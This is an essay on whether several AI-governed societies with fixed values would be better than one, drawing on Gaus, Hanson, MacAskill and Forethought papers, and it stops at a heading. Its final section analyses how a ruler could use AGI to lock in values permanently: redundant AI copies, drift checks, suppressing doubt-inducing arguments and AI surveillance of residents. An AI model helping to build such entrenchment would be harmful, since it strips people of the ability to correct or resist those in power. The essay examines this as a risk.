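Even an honest report may not persuade people with very different values. The philosopher Gerald Gaus made this problem central to his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) and restates the argument in a reply to critics, *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (2018).

Suppose a society can run each of four things (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) through markets, bureaucrats or votes. That makes 81 possible societies, and ten things would make 59,049. The arrangements also affect one another. Take a socialist who scores her society 50 for justice and her ideal society 100. In her ideal, people vote on everything except private goods, which they leave to the market. Her society now leaves everything to markets except public goods, which bureaucrats provide. Voting on public goods would bring it closer to her ideal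 but might lower its score to 40, because the rich would dominate the vote as long as markets set incomes. Letting bureaucrats set incomes would take it further from her ideal but might raise its score to 60. She has to choose between an improvement she can predict and an ideal she can only guess at, since nobody has seen how a society that different would work.

People who share one view of justice are therefore likely to get stuck with a mediocre society. Someone with a different view may notice a nearby improvement the others have missed. In another essay, *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (2018), Gaus calls moral diversity a critical resource for free societies that want to discover better ways of living.

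But the people most likely to see what a group has missed are also the hardest for it to understand. Gaus calls this the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. His example is a radical atheist who thinks religion is a kind of dementia and an evangelical who thinks the atheist is infected by evil. Neither will learn from the other's search for justice, since each thinks the other is barely making sense. Similarly, if Commune reported that its people were happier without property, Bazaar's ruler might conclude only that lazy people enjoy being lazy.

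Gaus's partial answer is a chain of intermediaries. The evangelical will listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. Ideas can pass along the chain even though the people at its ends despise each other. If each of the three links passes on half of the good ideas that reach it, only an eighth get through a single chain, but with ten independent chains an idea has a 74% chance of arriving. This solution needs many people with mixed views, and uniform spheres have none. No one in Abbey or Commune, for example, is both devout and partly communist.

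Gaus therefore thinks it is a mistake to deal with moral disagreement by dividing into like-minded communities, such as those in Nozick's utopia. He writes that to get justice right, "you must live with, and learn from, those who get it ...". People in like-minded communities can act on the view of justice they prefer, but they lose the critics who might have corrected it.

He prefers experiments on one or a few rules at a time, by people who still share most other rules with their neighbours. In the 1960s, university students adopted new sexual norms, which much of society later took up and some places rejected. They could not change the rules of property in this way unless they retreated to a commune, because property works only if nearly everyone follows the same rules. This is one point in favour of large separate societies, since a sphere could test a system of property or taxation that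 a circle of friends could not.

### Muldoon's more hopeful view

Large collective trials are central to the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's reading of Mill. As Schliesser reports, Muldoon (2015) argues that experiments in living can test rules for living together as well as individual ideas of a good life. They can also show why some existing arrangements work so well, so they need not lead to reform. He doesn't expect a final answer, because new trials and criticism will continue.

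Muldoon is more hopeful than Gaus's dilemma might suggest because he doesn't think people have to agree on reasons first. People with different values work out arrangements in practice, and the reasons for those arrangements emerge in the process. If Catholics, atheists and Hindus have shared a school system for fifty years and all want to keep it, an outsider has some reason to think it would suit other people too, without having to accept anyone's theology.

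His hope depends on a varied population inside the experiment. He reads Mill as holding that a society's rules are better justified when fewer of its people share the same idea of the good. A religious court that satisfies a population of believers has passed an easy test, and Abbey's court could never face a harder one.

### How footbinding ended

In *On Liberty*, Mill compared English conformity to Chinese footbinding, in which families tightly bandaged young girls' feet to keep them small, often crippling them. He also wrote that if China were ever to improve further, foreigners would have to do it. Footbinding collapsed a few decades later. In Dingxian, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and almost zero by 1919, according to figures cited by the political scientist Gerry Mackie.

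In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that contact with outsiders helped to end footbinding by changing what Chinese people considered honourable. Chinese critics had long pointed out that the custom caused pain for no good purpose. But in the late nineteenth century, missionaries and other foreigners campaigned against it while China was losing wars to foreign powers, and educated Chinese began to see it as a national disgrace. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that it made China an object of ridicule abroad.

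Mackie argued in 1996 that parents bound their daughters' feet because men's families expected it, so a family that stopped alone would have ruined its daughter's marriage prospects. Reformers solved this by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, it was safe to stop. This explains the speed of the change and fits well with Appiah's account, because shame gave people a motive and the pledges let them act on it.

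A third explanation is economic. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates used interviews with more than 1,800 elderly rural women to argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork. When factory-made cloth made that work worthless, families had less reason to bind their daughters' feet. If they are right about the villages, foreign trade and machinery did more to end footbinding there than foreign opinion did.

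A character in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, defends the general theory that moral change comes from rising wealth and not from moral discovery. The theory fits the end of footbinding badly, since average incomes in China rose very little in the decades when the practice disappeared.

None of these explanations makes the end of footbinding look much like learning from an experiment. Manchu women, who belonged to China's ruling people, didn't bind their feet, and neither did Hakka women in the south. Chinese families had therefore known for centuries that women could live and marry well with natural feet. Outsiders contributed embarrassment, help with organising and competition from cheap cloth rather than new evidence. The ruler of a sphere could easily shut out all three. Embarrassment works only on people who care what foreigners think, and the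 pledge societies needed families who were free to organise against a custom that most of their neighbours still followed.

### What decides which way of life spreads?

One way of life can replace another without anyone learning anything. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* (2025) that most cultural progress has come from a kind of natural selection, which is now failing. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. If one drifted into bad habits, war, famine or disease weakened it and its neighbours took its place. States have since merged these cultures into a few hundred national ones, and Hanson thinks the world's elites now share a single culture. Cultures also rarely die now, because of peace and wealth.

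Companies still try out huge numbers of products and business practices, so Hanson doesn't think all innovation is failing. He is worried about norms that individuals can't easily change by themselves, such as those concerning marriage and children. Activists keep changing these norms, but nothing weeds out the bad changes. Falling birth rates are his main evidence. He expects insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to dominate the world in a few centuries. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would number about 13 billion after 300 years, though almost anything could interrupt such a trend.

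AI spheres would do badly by Hanson's standard, partly because there would be too few of them. If cultures' fitness to survive follows a bell curve, the fittest of 100,000 cultures would on average be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.9 for the fittest of 300 and 0.8 for the fittest of three. Selection also requires less fit cultures to disappear, and none would if defence dominance protects every sphere. Spheres could supply only the isolation that Hanson thinks deep cultural differences need. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay on his argument, expresses doubt that subsidising unusual communities could create more variety, because children will join the mainstream culture unless their community is very insular. A sphere could be insular enough to keep its children.

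Critics have questioned what Hanson wants selection to achieve. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, points out that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should. The things Hanson says he would miss, such as liberalism and innovation, are values of the losing culture. A commenter, apparently Hanson, accepts that people want to save what they value in their own culture, and says the outside view is meant to show them that it is under threat. *Our Big Oops* similarly argues that people who want to achieve anything through their distant descendants need a culture that will last.

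A good culture may have to survive to do lasting good, but survival doesn't make a culture good. Two equally large societies could differ in both happiness and growth. If people in one rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and its population grows by 1% a year, while people in the other rate theirs at 4 and it grows by 2%, then after a century the unhappier society has 73% of the people, and the average rating has fallen from 6 to about 5.1. Conquest favors military power, and slave-owning empires were good at it for thousands of years. Migration favors societies that offer what migrants want, which is often higher wages. Copying comes closest to Mill's idea, but people copy only what they can see and already value.

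Some philosophers think selection can do better than this. In *Morality and evolution 2* (2014), Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue that moral truths are truths about human cooperation and the practices that support it. Groups benefit from cooperating, so selection can favour people who get those truths right. The argument is plausible for honesty and fair dealing among neighbours. It is much less plausible for the treatment of farm animals, which can't reward a society for treating them well, or of foreigners whom a cooperative army can rob. It would also be weaker in a sphere where machines do the work.

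Hanson himself is uneasy about the remedies. He writes that dividing the world into many insular groups would slow innovation, and that bringing back war, poverty and disease would do obvious harm. In October 2026 he was still looking for ways to adapt culture without "mass death and fragmentation".

### Variety among people or among societies?

Unlike Hanson's argument, a recent case for moral diversity does not depend on failure and death. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who think it is good for people to have different moral priorities, within limits that exclude Nazis. A society in which people care intensely about different things can cure cancer, help the homeless and protest against bad government all at once. Some people will also explore unusual moral ideas, and although most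 of these will be mistaken, a few may turn out to be right, as the first abolitionists' ideas did. People also do better when they can adopt priorities that suit their temperaments, since some thrive in caregiving and others in battle or solitary work.

These are mostly reasons for variety among people who live together. A sphere full of cancer researchers would still need someone to protest against its government, and protesters in another sphere couldn't do that for it. A born carer likewise needs a role that suits her where she lives. Exploration is the only one of these reasons that differences between societies could serve, and even there the example of the abolitionists favours variety within them. Abolitionists were a small minority, and many lived in slave-owning or slave-trading countries, where they could petition parliaments and refuse to buy sugar. If every society had been internally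 uniform, the slaveholding ones would have had no abolitionists.

Schwitzgebel adds that diversity is valuable for its own sake. He imagines a distant planet that nobody from Earth will ever see, and expects most readers to hope that its inhabitants have different values and ideas. This is the most promising argument for between-sphere diversity, because it doesn't require anyone to learn or move. A planet with an Abbey, a Bazaar and a Commune does seem better than one with three Abbeys. But the people on Schwitzgebel's planet argue, feel drawn to their opposites and work together despite deep disagreement. They could hardly do that if each lived among copies of themselves.

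One of Schwitzgebel's readers objects that moral correctness should come before variety. Nobody should want one last slaveholding society to survive because it makes the world more diverse. Schwitzgebel partly allows for this, since he defends diversity only within reasonable disagreement, where he thinks there is often no single best answer. Philosophers disagree about how many moral questions are like that, and whether careful reflection would eventually lead people to agree on the rest. If a question does have a right answer, variety in people's views on it is useful only if it is temporary.

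## Are several fixed value systems better than one?

If rulers freeze their values, the differences between spheres become permanent, so later generations can't learn from them. Several frozen systems might still be safer than one, because nobody knows which values are right and three systems are more likely than one to include a good one. But a good sphere might rule only a third of the world, so the case for several systems depends heavily on how much it could achieve there.

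### Three chances instead of one

Suppose each ruler has a 0.2 chance of good values, independently of the others. Good values are worth 1 if they rule everywhere, and all other values are worth 0. A single world ruler then gives an expected value of 0.2.

With three equal spheres, the chance that none is good is 0.512. The chance that exactly one is good is 0.384, exactly two 0.096, and all three 0.008. If value is proportional to the share of the world under good values, the average is again 0.2, but the risk is now split across three separate thirds of the world.

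The expected value changes if value isn't proportional to share. If value grows with the square root of the share, one good sphere out of three is worth 0.58, and the expected value of three spheres rises to 0.31. This rule might suit someone who cares most that a good society exists somewhere. But some good values, such as a commitment never to build a weapon that could kill everyone, achieve little until almost everybody follows them. If value grows with the square of the share, the expected value falls to 0.09.

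| What happens with three spheres | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Frozen, value proportional to share | 0.2 |
| Frozen, value grows with the square root of share | 0.31 |
| Frozen, value grows with the square of share | 0.09 |
| All copy a good sphere if there is one | 0.488 |
| All copy the strongest sphere | 0.2 |

The chance that at least one of the three spheres is good is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. This would be the expected value of having three spheres only if the others recognised the good sphere and copied it, and frozen spheres do neither.

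Suppose instead that the spheres copy whichever one is strongest. If strength is unrelated to how good a sphere's values are, the strongest sphere is a random draw and the expected value is again 0.2. If more ruthless spheres win, so that good values prevail only when all three spheres have them, the expected value is 0.008. Competition between value systems therefore helps only if better values tend to win.

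Adding more spheres brings limited gains. With ten, the chance that at least one is good is 0.89, but under the square-root rule, the expected value of frozen spheres cannot exceed 0.45 however many there are.

### When some values are terrible

Suppose each ruler also has a 0.1 chance of having terrible values, with an outcome worth −1 if a ruler with such values controls the whole world. If harm is proportional to the share of the world a ruler controls, terrible values subtract 0.1 on average, whether there is one ruler or three. In a world of 300 million people, an average of 30 million live under a ruler with terrible values in either case.

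Three spheres distribute the risks differently from a single ruler, though. They raise the chance that somebody lives under terrible values from 0.1 to 0.271, but lower the chance that everybody does from 0.1 to 0.001. People who most fear having no refuge anywhere should prefer three spheres, but a single ruler is better for anyone who thinks terrible values in one sphere are nearly as bad as in all three. Under the square-root rule, which reflects that view, three spheres raise the expected harm from 0.1 to 0.16.

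Three spheres do much worse if a terrible one can ruin its neighbours. Suppose a single terrible sphere makes the whole world worth −1. The chance that at least one of the three is terrible is 0.271, and good spheres count only if no neighbour is terrible, which lowers their contribution from 0.2 to 0.162. The total is about −0.11, compared with +0.1 for a single ruler. Defence dominance makes it harder to rescue people from a cruel ruler, but it also prevents this outcome by stopping a terrible sphere from ruining its neighbours.

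### Mistakes that spheres share

It is probably too generous to assume that the spheres make mistakes independently. All three spheres in the earlier example made the same mistake about farm animals, and today's rival AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Rulers who win a struggle for power may also all be ambitious and ruthless.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three spheres end up with the same values, and that their values are otherwise independent. The chance that at least one is good falls from 0.488 to 0.344, and the expected value under the square-root rule falls from 0.31 to 0.25. The chance that all three are terrible rises from 0.001 to about 0.05, because spheres that share the same values provide little insurance against bad ones.

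Rivalry could have the opposite effect if rulers choose their values to contrast with one another's. If at most one of the three value systems could be good, the chance of having a good one would be 0.6. But opposing a neighbour's values doesn't help a ruler find better ones, and it would make the spheres less likely to copy whichever one had good values.

### Would careful reflection bring agreement?

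Rulers might avoid the gamble by asking superintelligent advisers to help them think for a long time before fixing any values. If such reflection led everyone to the right values, one ruler would do as well as three. Many readers of early drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching them. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the paper, are much less hopeful.

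Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that people with different worldviews agree on the value of health and wealth. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people can get exactly what they want. Today, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfied desires matter can both support curing a disease. With enough technology, the first might create beings in constant, featureless bliss who hardly want anything, and the second would see that as a waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

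Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. Some convergence came from pressure. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation forbidding it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Other reforms came because mistreated people protested. Chickens can't protest, though people kill about 200 million of them a day, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

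Superintelligent advisers would help rulers correct factual errors and bad logic, but rulers might not want their basic commitments questioned. Politicians already choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. A ruler of Abbey could likewise ask for a million years' worth of reflection on how best to serve the faith, but forbid the conclusion that it is false.

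There is also a philosophical reason for doubt. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them are unmoved, or so demanding that people avoid learning them. If no such truths exist, nothing makes people who start with different values converge. Even two people who agree that the best world contains the most pleasure would have to agree on which of a vast range of experiences nobody has had are best, and on what kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources.

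If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, any one ruler's chance of reaching the right values may be far below 0.2. If it were one in a million, having three independent spheres would raise the chance that at least one ruler succeeds to only about three in a million. The world would then gain much from having several value systems only if there were a great many of them or if a rare good one could have influence beyond its own territory.

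### Trading without agreeing

Moral trade could give it that influence, because both sides gain by their own moral standards and nobody has to change their mind. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) gives an example in which Victoria cares about farm animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. He still thinks animals don't matter morally, but each of them believes the deal has improved the world.

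Even opponents can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against them, the gifts would roughly cancel out, so they could both give to Oxfam instead.

Frozen spheres could make similar deals. Suppose Commune cares about animals and Abbey doesn't, but Abbey wants its pilgrims to be able to visit a shrine in Commune. Abbey closes its cruellest farms, and in return Commune opens the shrine to the pilgrims. The animals benefit just as they would have if Abbey had learned from Commune's example.

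Ord sees trust as the main practical obstacle. Commune has to check that the farms stay closed, which inspectors could do. It also has to believe that Abbey wouldn't have closed them anyway, though no contract or inspection could prove this. Offers of payment may also encourage bad behaviour, because someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers they thought made things worse.

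Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts far more reliable and to find deals that people would miss. The gains could be enormous when the parties want different things. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. If the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings with plenty of both.

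The gains from trade shrink when each party wants as much as possible of something very specific. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, even though they seem to have more in common, because no act of worship serves both gods. Two spheres built around rival creeds might likewise have little to trade.

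### Threats

Spheres with different values can also threaten one another if they are in contact. If Commune cares about animals and Bazaar doesn't, Bazaar's ruler could threaten to breed billions of animals in misery unless Commune hands over territory. Commune loses whether or not it gives in. A single world ruler has no rival to threaten, so this is a disadvantage of having several value systems.

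Even rare threats could do great damage if suffering counts for more than happiness. Suppose a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does ten times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If rulers use 5% of the world's resources to carry out threats and the rest well, the result is worth 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45 out of a possible 1. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

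How much trade and threats matter depends on whether value has a ceiling. On a bounded view, a modest share of resources might be enough to get close to that ceiling. On an unbounded view, twice the resources can always do about twice as much good, so a group that controls 1% of resources misses most of what it cares about. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether trade would lead to a "mostly-great future", one that achieves most of the value it could.

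| If the correct moral view has... | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, with goods able to offset bads | Likely | Likely |
| A ceiling, with bads counting for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Separate totals for goods and bads, with a ceiling on goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The third row is the least obvious. If goods have a separate ceiling, once the world reaches it, more happiness can't make up for any suffering that threats have caused. For views with no ceiling, the outlook depends mainly on whether the best use of resources happens to suit other people's values, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is unlikely.

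They also list concentrated power as an obstacle, because trade can serve the right values only if somebody with something to trade holds them, which is less likely in a world of three rulers. If the rulers make decisions jointly, two of them could also outvote the third and ban what it values most, even if they hardly care about the matter themselves.

### How many people need power?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if the first project to build AGI became a world government. They would prefer that a coalition of democracies run the project, rather than one country or all countries, partly for the sake of moral diversity. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more.

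Counting this way assumes that each tenfold increase is worth about as much as the last. It also counts only the people whose values affect decisions, not everyone governed. Three spheres that obey their rulers represent three people, or about half an order of magnitude more than a single dictator. Three democracies, each with 100 million citizens, together represent 300 million. On this argument, giving residents a say matters far more than adding a second or third sphere.

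Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, from April 2026, tries to work out the best number more carefully. It divides powerful people into types:

- "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to create flourishing lives of many kinds.
- "Rivals" also want vast resources, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves.
- "Easygoers" are satisfied with a good life near home and care little about distant galaxies.

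Suppose everyone can bid for parts of space. Easygoers drive up prices nearby, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide the space farther away, so the bodhisattvas' share of the value is their number divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000, a single random ruler gives an expected value of 0.0001 out of 1. Three random people bidding give 0.0003, and 10,000 give 0.43. Adding more people raises the expected value toward a limit of 0.5.

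The auction also shows how three frozen spheres could do better than one without copying anybody. Suppose each ruler has a 0.2 chance of being a bodhisattva, 0.2 of being a rival and 0.6 of being easygoing. One ruler gives an expected value of 0.2, but three give 0.39, because easygoing rulers leave most of space to others. This doesn't help a person living under a bad but easygoing ruler, because that person's own sphere doesn't change.

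Nobody knows how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought multiplies rough guesses about how many people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting and the right starting intuitions, and gets a range from one person in four to one in a million. Averaged over that range, each tenfold increase in the number of powerful people helps by about the same amount until there are 100,000 to a million of them, then the benefit levels off. If so, the last two of MacAskill and Hadshar's eight tenfold increases add little.

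Powerful people could also improve one another's thinking. A dictator may hear only from flatterers, whereas equals can argue back. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having ten to a hundred powerful people instead of one, as long as they talk to each other. A larger group, up to about 10,000 people, is also more likely to include someone who uses AI to make the best case for every known value system. Frozen spheres would miss both benefits, because their rulers wouldn't act on a better argument even if they heard one.

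A larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", somebody willing to ruin the universe or to risk doing so for gain. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. If one destroyer is enough to wipe out all value, the best number of powerful people falls to about 10,000. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and estimates that the best number overall is 10,000 to a million. The number is probably higher if fairness and legitimacy are also considered.

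These estimates assume that powerful people differ from each other as much as randomly chosen humans do. Members of a group that seized power together would be much more alike, and people who seize power may be worse than average. The exact numbers are very uncertain, but two or three rulers is so far below the estimated range that it would probably be too few even if the estimates were far off.

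### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses an imaginary society to explain another advantage of large numbers. In this society, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", Forethought's name for something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone values their own simulations a thousand times more than the same amount of consensium.

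If each person acts alone, they all use their own galaxy to simulate themselves. But if they all switch to consensium, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much as those simulations, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own standards. Forethought calls consensium a moral public good, meaning that many people want it to exist for moral reasons and its existence satisfies all of them.

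If each person values the shared good at a fraction m of their private one, the deal works only if at least 1/m people take part. For three rulers, m must be at least a third. In its work on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that m could be anywhere from one in a million to 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, there is about an 8% chance that three rulers would value the shared good enough, while a million people almost certainly would.

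Having many people isn't enough if they don't coordinate. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people share $100 trillion. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the shared good. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate. A single ruler with the same tastes would spend $400 on basic needs and everything else on private projects.

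Coordinating to fund a shared good is hard because each person would like everyone else to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails if one person refuses, while one that needs only 90% to sign tempts each person to be in the other 10%. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely among people but have only one government, or a fairly small number, that can tax them.

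Three democracies could do this quite well, since each could tax its own citizens and they would need only a treaty among themselves. Three autocracies would have just as few governments, but those governments would have only three people to please. So the argument doesn't support uniform spheres with one ruler each, though it doesn't count against having a few large states.

Forethought doesn't claim that the result holds for all kinds of preferences. Coordination wouldn't change what some people spend on good causes, because they give a fixed share of their income however much good the money does. If private wants are easily satisfied, a dictator may have more left for shared goods than millions of separate people would. What people count as a shared good could also be bad, as when most of them want to punish wrongdoers far too harshly.

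A more speculative exception rests on the view, held by some decision theorists, that your choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. A lone dictator who accepted this might put resources into shared goods, expecting that countless distant rulers were doing the same. The number of rulers on Earth would then matter much less.

### Is variety valuable in itself?

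In the arguments so far, variety is useful only as a way to get good values into power or to help them spread. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill argues that variety in itself also makes a world better. If so, three fixed value systems might be better than one even if all of them were equally good.

MacAskill compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, people live excellent lives of very different kinds. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in Variety and lives exactly the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite because they include two principles. The first is that raising some people's wellbeing without lowering anyone's makes a world better. The second is that only the number of people at each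 level of wellbeing matters, not who or what they are. The first principle implies that raising everyone in Variety to the level of its happiest person would improve that world. The second implies that the improved world would be exactly as good as Homogeneity. Together, they imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety.

MacAskill instead pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it. More experiences of the same kind brighten that area by less and less, up to a limit. The value of a world is the total light.

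In a simplified version, the wheel is a grid of nine squares. Each of eight kinds of good experience lights its own square and the squares that touch it. A square that receives an amount x of wellbeing has brightness x/(x + 1), which is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.75 when x is 3, and always below 1. A world that repeats one kind of experience forever can light at most six squares, so its value stays below 6, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

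MacAskill also likes this approach because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of wonderful lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Barely good experiences can light only a small part of the wheel, however many there are. Critics reply that he has simply assumed this limit.

For AI spheres, the size of the wheel matters most. In the full theory, each experience lights only a tiny area, and a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of squares. Three spheres that each repeated a single experience would light three times as much as one such sphere, but almost the whole wheel would still be dark. Real residents of Abbey would differ in temperament, work and love, so they would light far more than a single point, but most of the light would then come from variety inside the spheres. Two different lives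 also add the same amount of light whether they are in the same street or in different spheres, so differences between spheres have no special value on this view.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better, and offers that person nothing in return. In a follow-up post answering comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts that no individual gains, but replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world. He says a rule against all such claims would also exclude any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. He compares this to a single life, arguing that most people would choose a long life of many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of their best moment, even if they could never get bored. On his view, the varied life is richer as a whole,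 even though each less-than-perfect moment in it could have been better.

The comparison works only if a world is enough like a life. Nobody lives through all the lives in a world the way one person lives through all the moments of a life. *The reified referent* (2026), a forum post, compares sacrificing real welfare for variety that nobody experiences to decorating "a gallery that has no visitors". It imagines two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other.

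Sealed spheres are very like those rooms. If people in Abbey and Bazaar never hear of each other, neither population benefits from the difference between them. That doesn't refute MacAskill or the intuition in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that a distant planet is better if its inhabitants have different values. The forum post's author also concedes that nobody experiences a world's total wellbeing, but thinks that adding up real feelings is easier to defend than valuing a pattern nobody feels. Anyone who sides with MacAskill still has to decide how much real happiness that pattern is worth.

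Suffering is the hardest case for the view, as MacAskill acknowledges. If bad experiences saturate in the same way as good ones, then once there is enough torture of one kind, another victim of the same torture makes the world hardly any worse. If a second cruel sphere copied the first one's prisons, each new prisoner would add less to the world's badness than the one before. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* points out that the torture is just as bad for the new victim. MacAskill could avoid this implication by adding up suffering in the ordinary way, but then the world could get worse without limit while good had a ceiling. Preventing even a tiny chance of vast suffering might then outweigh everything else.

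## Would AI spheres stay open to change?

A sphere with frozen values would keep its founders' mistakes, so a great deal depends on whether rulers could freeze their values and whether rivals would stop them. No ruler has ever kept values frozen for long. AGI might make this possible, though nobody has shown that it would, and rivalry would probably be a weaker safeguard than it used to be.

### How an AGI could preserve a constitution

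Past regimes changed partly because rulers died, officials lost faith and later generations read the founding texts differently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how AGI could remove these sources of change, building on the argument of *AGI and Lock-in*. If Abbey's ruler wanted the religious law to last, the ruler could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the law and to have its enforcement as a goal.
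2. Let the AGI run the country, or build all police and military machines to obey the law and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Restart an original copy from time to time to check that later systems, which have learned new things, still have the original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

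Storage errors are easy to prevent. Suppose each stored copy of a number has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. But copying doesn't help if the AGI misunderstood the law from the start, because every copy then contains the same misunderstanding.

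Stopping an AGI's values from drifting as it learns is harder. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several fresh copies judge each difficult case, with the arguments presented in different orders to check whether the order changes the verdict. Systems that have learned little could supervise those that have learned more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that a regime could also keep replacing its AI workers with new copies of one loyal model. An especially cautious ruler could ban philosophy. If some argument regularly made Abbey's AI systems doubt the faith, the ruler could train simple systems to recognise that argument and keep it away from the others.

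Rebels would have little chance against such a regime, because it wouldn't need human soldiers who might change sides. It could even assign an AI to watch each resident. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that rate the annual cost would be about $2,400 after twenty years.

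Rulers who don't age would never have to hand over power. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. Even a mortal ruler could design successors who agree with him, and perhaps a population that does too. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences as well. A ruler who was certain that nobody would ever want to rebel wouldn't need surveillance, so a society could be closed to change without looking repressive.

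Values may also harden without any such plan. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions shape users, users shape AI, and AI shapes institutions, so that each slows change in the others. In the model, values that a developer builds into the AI make subcultures less distinct, even if people have little influence on one another. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should serve, raises the concern that an AI trained on a society's existing preferences will supply fluent justifications for them, including for favouritism towards one's own group. The paper also cites evidence that values can outlast institutions without AI. Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic capital today.

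### Ten years, then twenty

A ruler doesn't need all this technology at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

This works only if the risk of losing power shrinks fast enough. Suppose the first period lasts about ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, the chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and the regime will almost certainly fall eventually. An ordinary regime with a 1% risk every year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium.

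Rulers may start down this path for ordinary reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI could pack many decades' worth of wars and upheavals into a few years, so rulers might need very stable institutions to survive. Once they had those, making them even more stable might take little extra effort. They also wouldn't have to decide at the start which values to fix. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone writes a permanent constitution.

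### What rivals used to change

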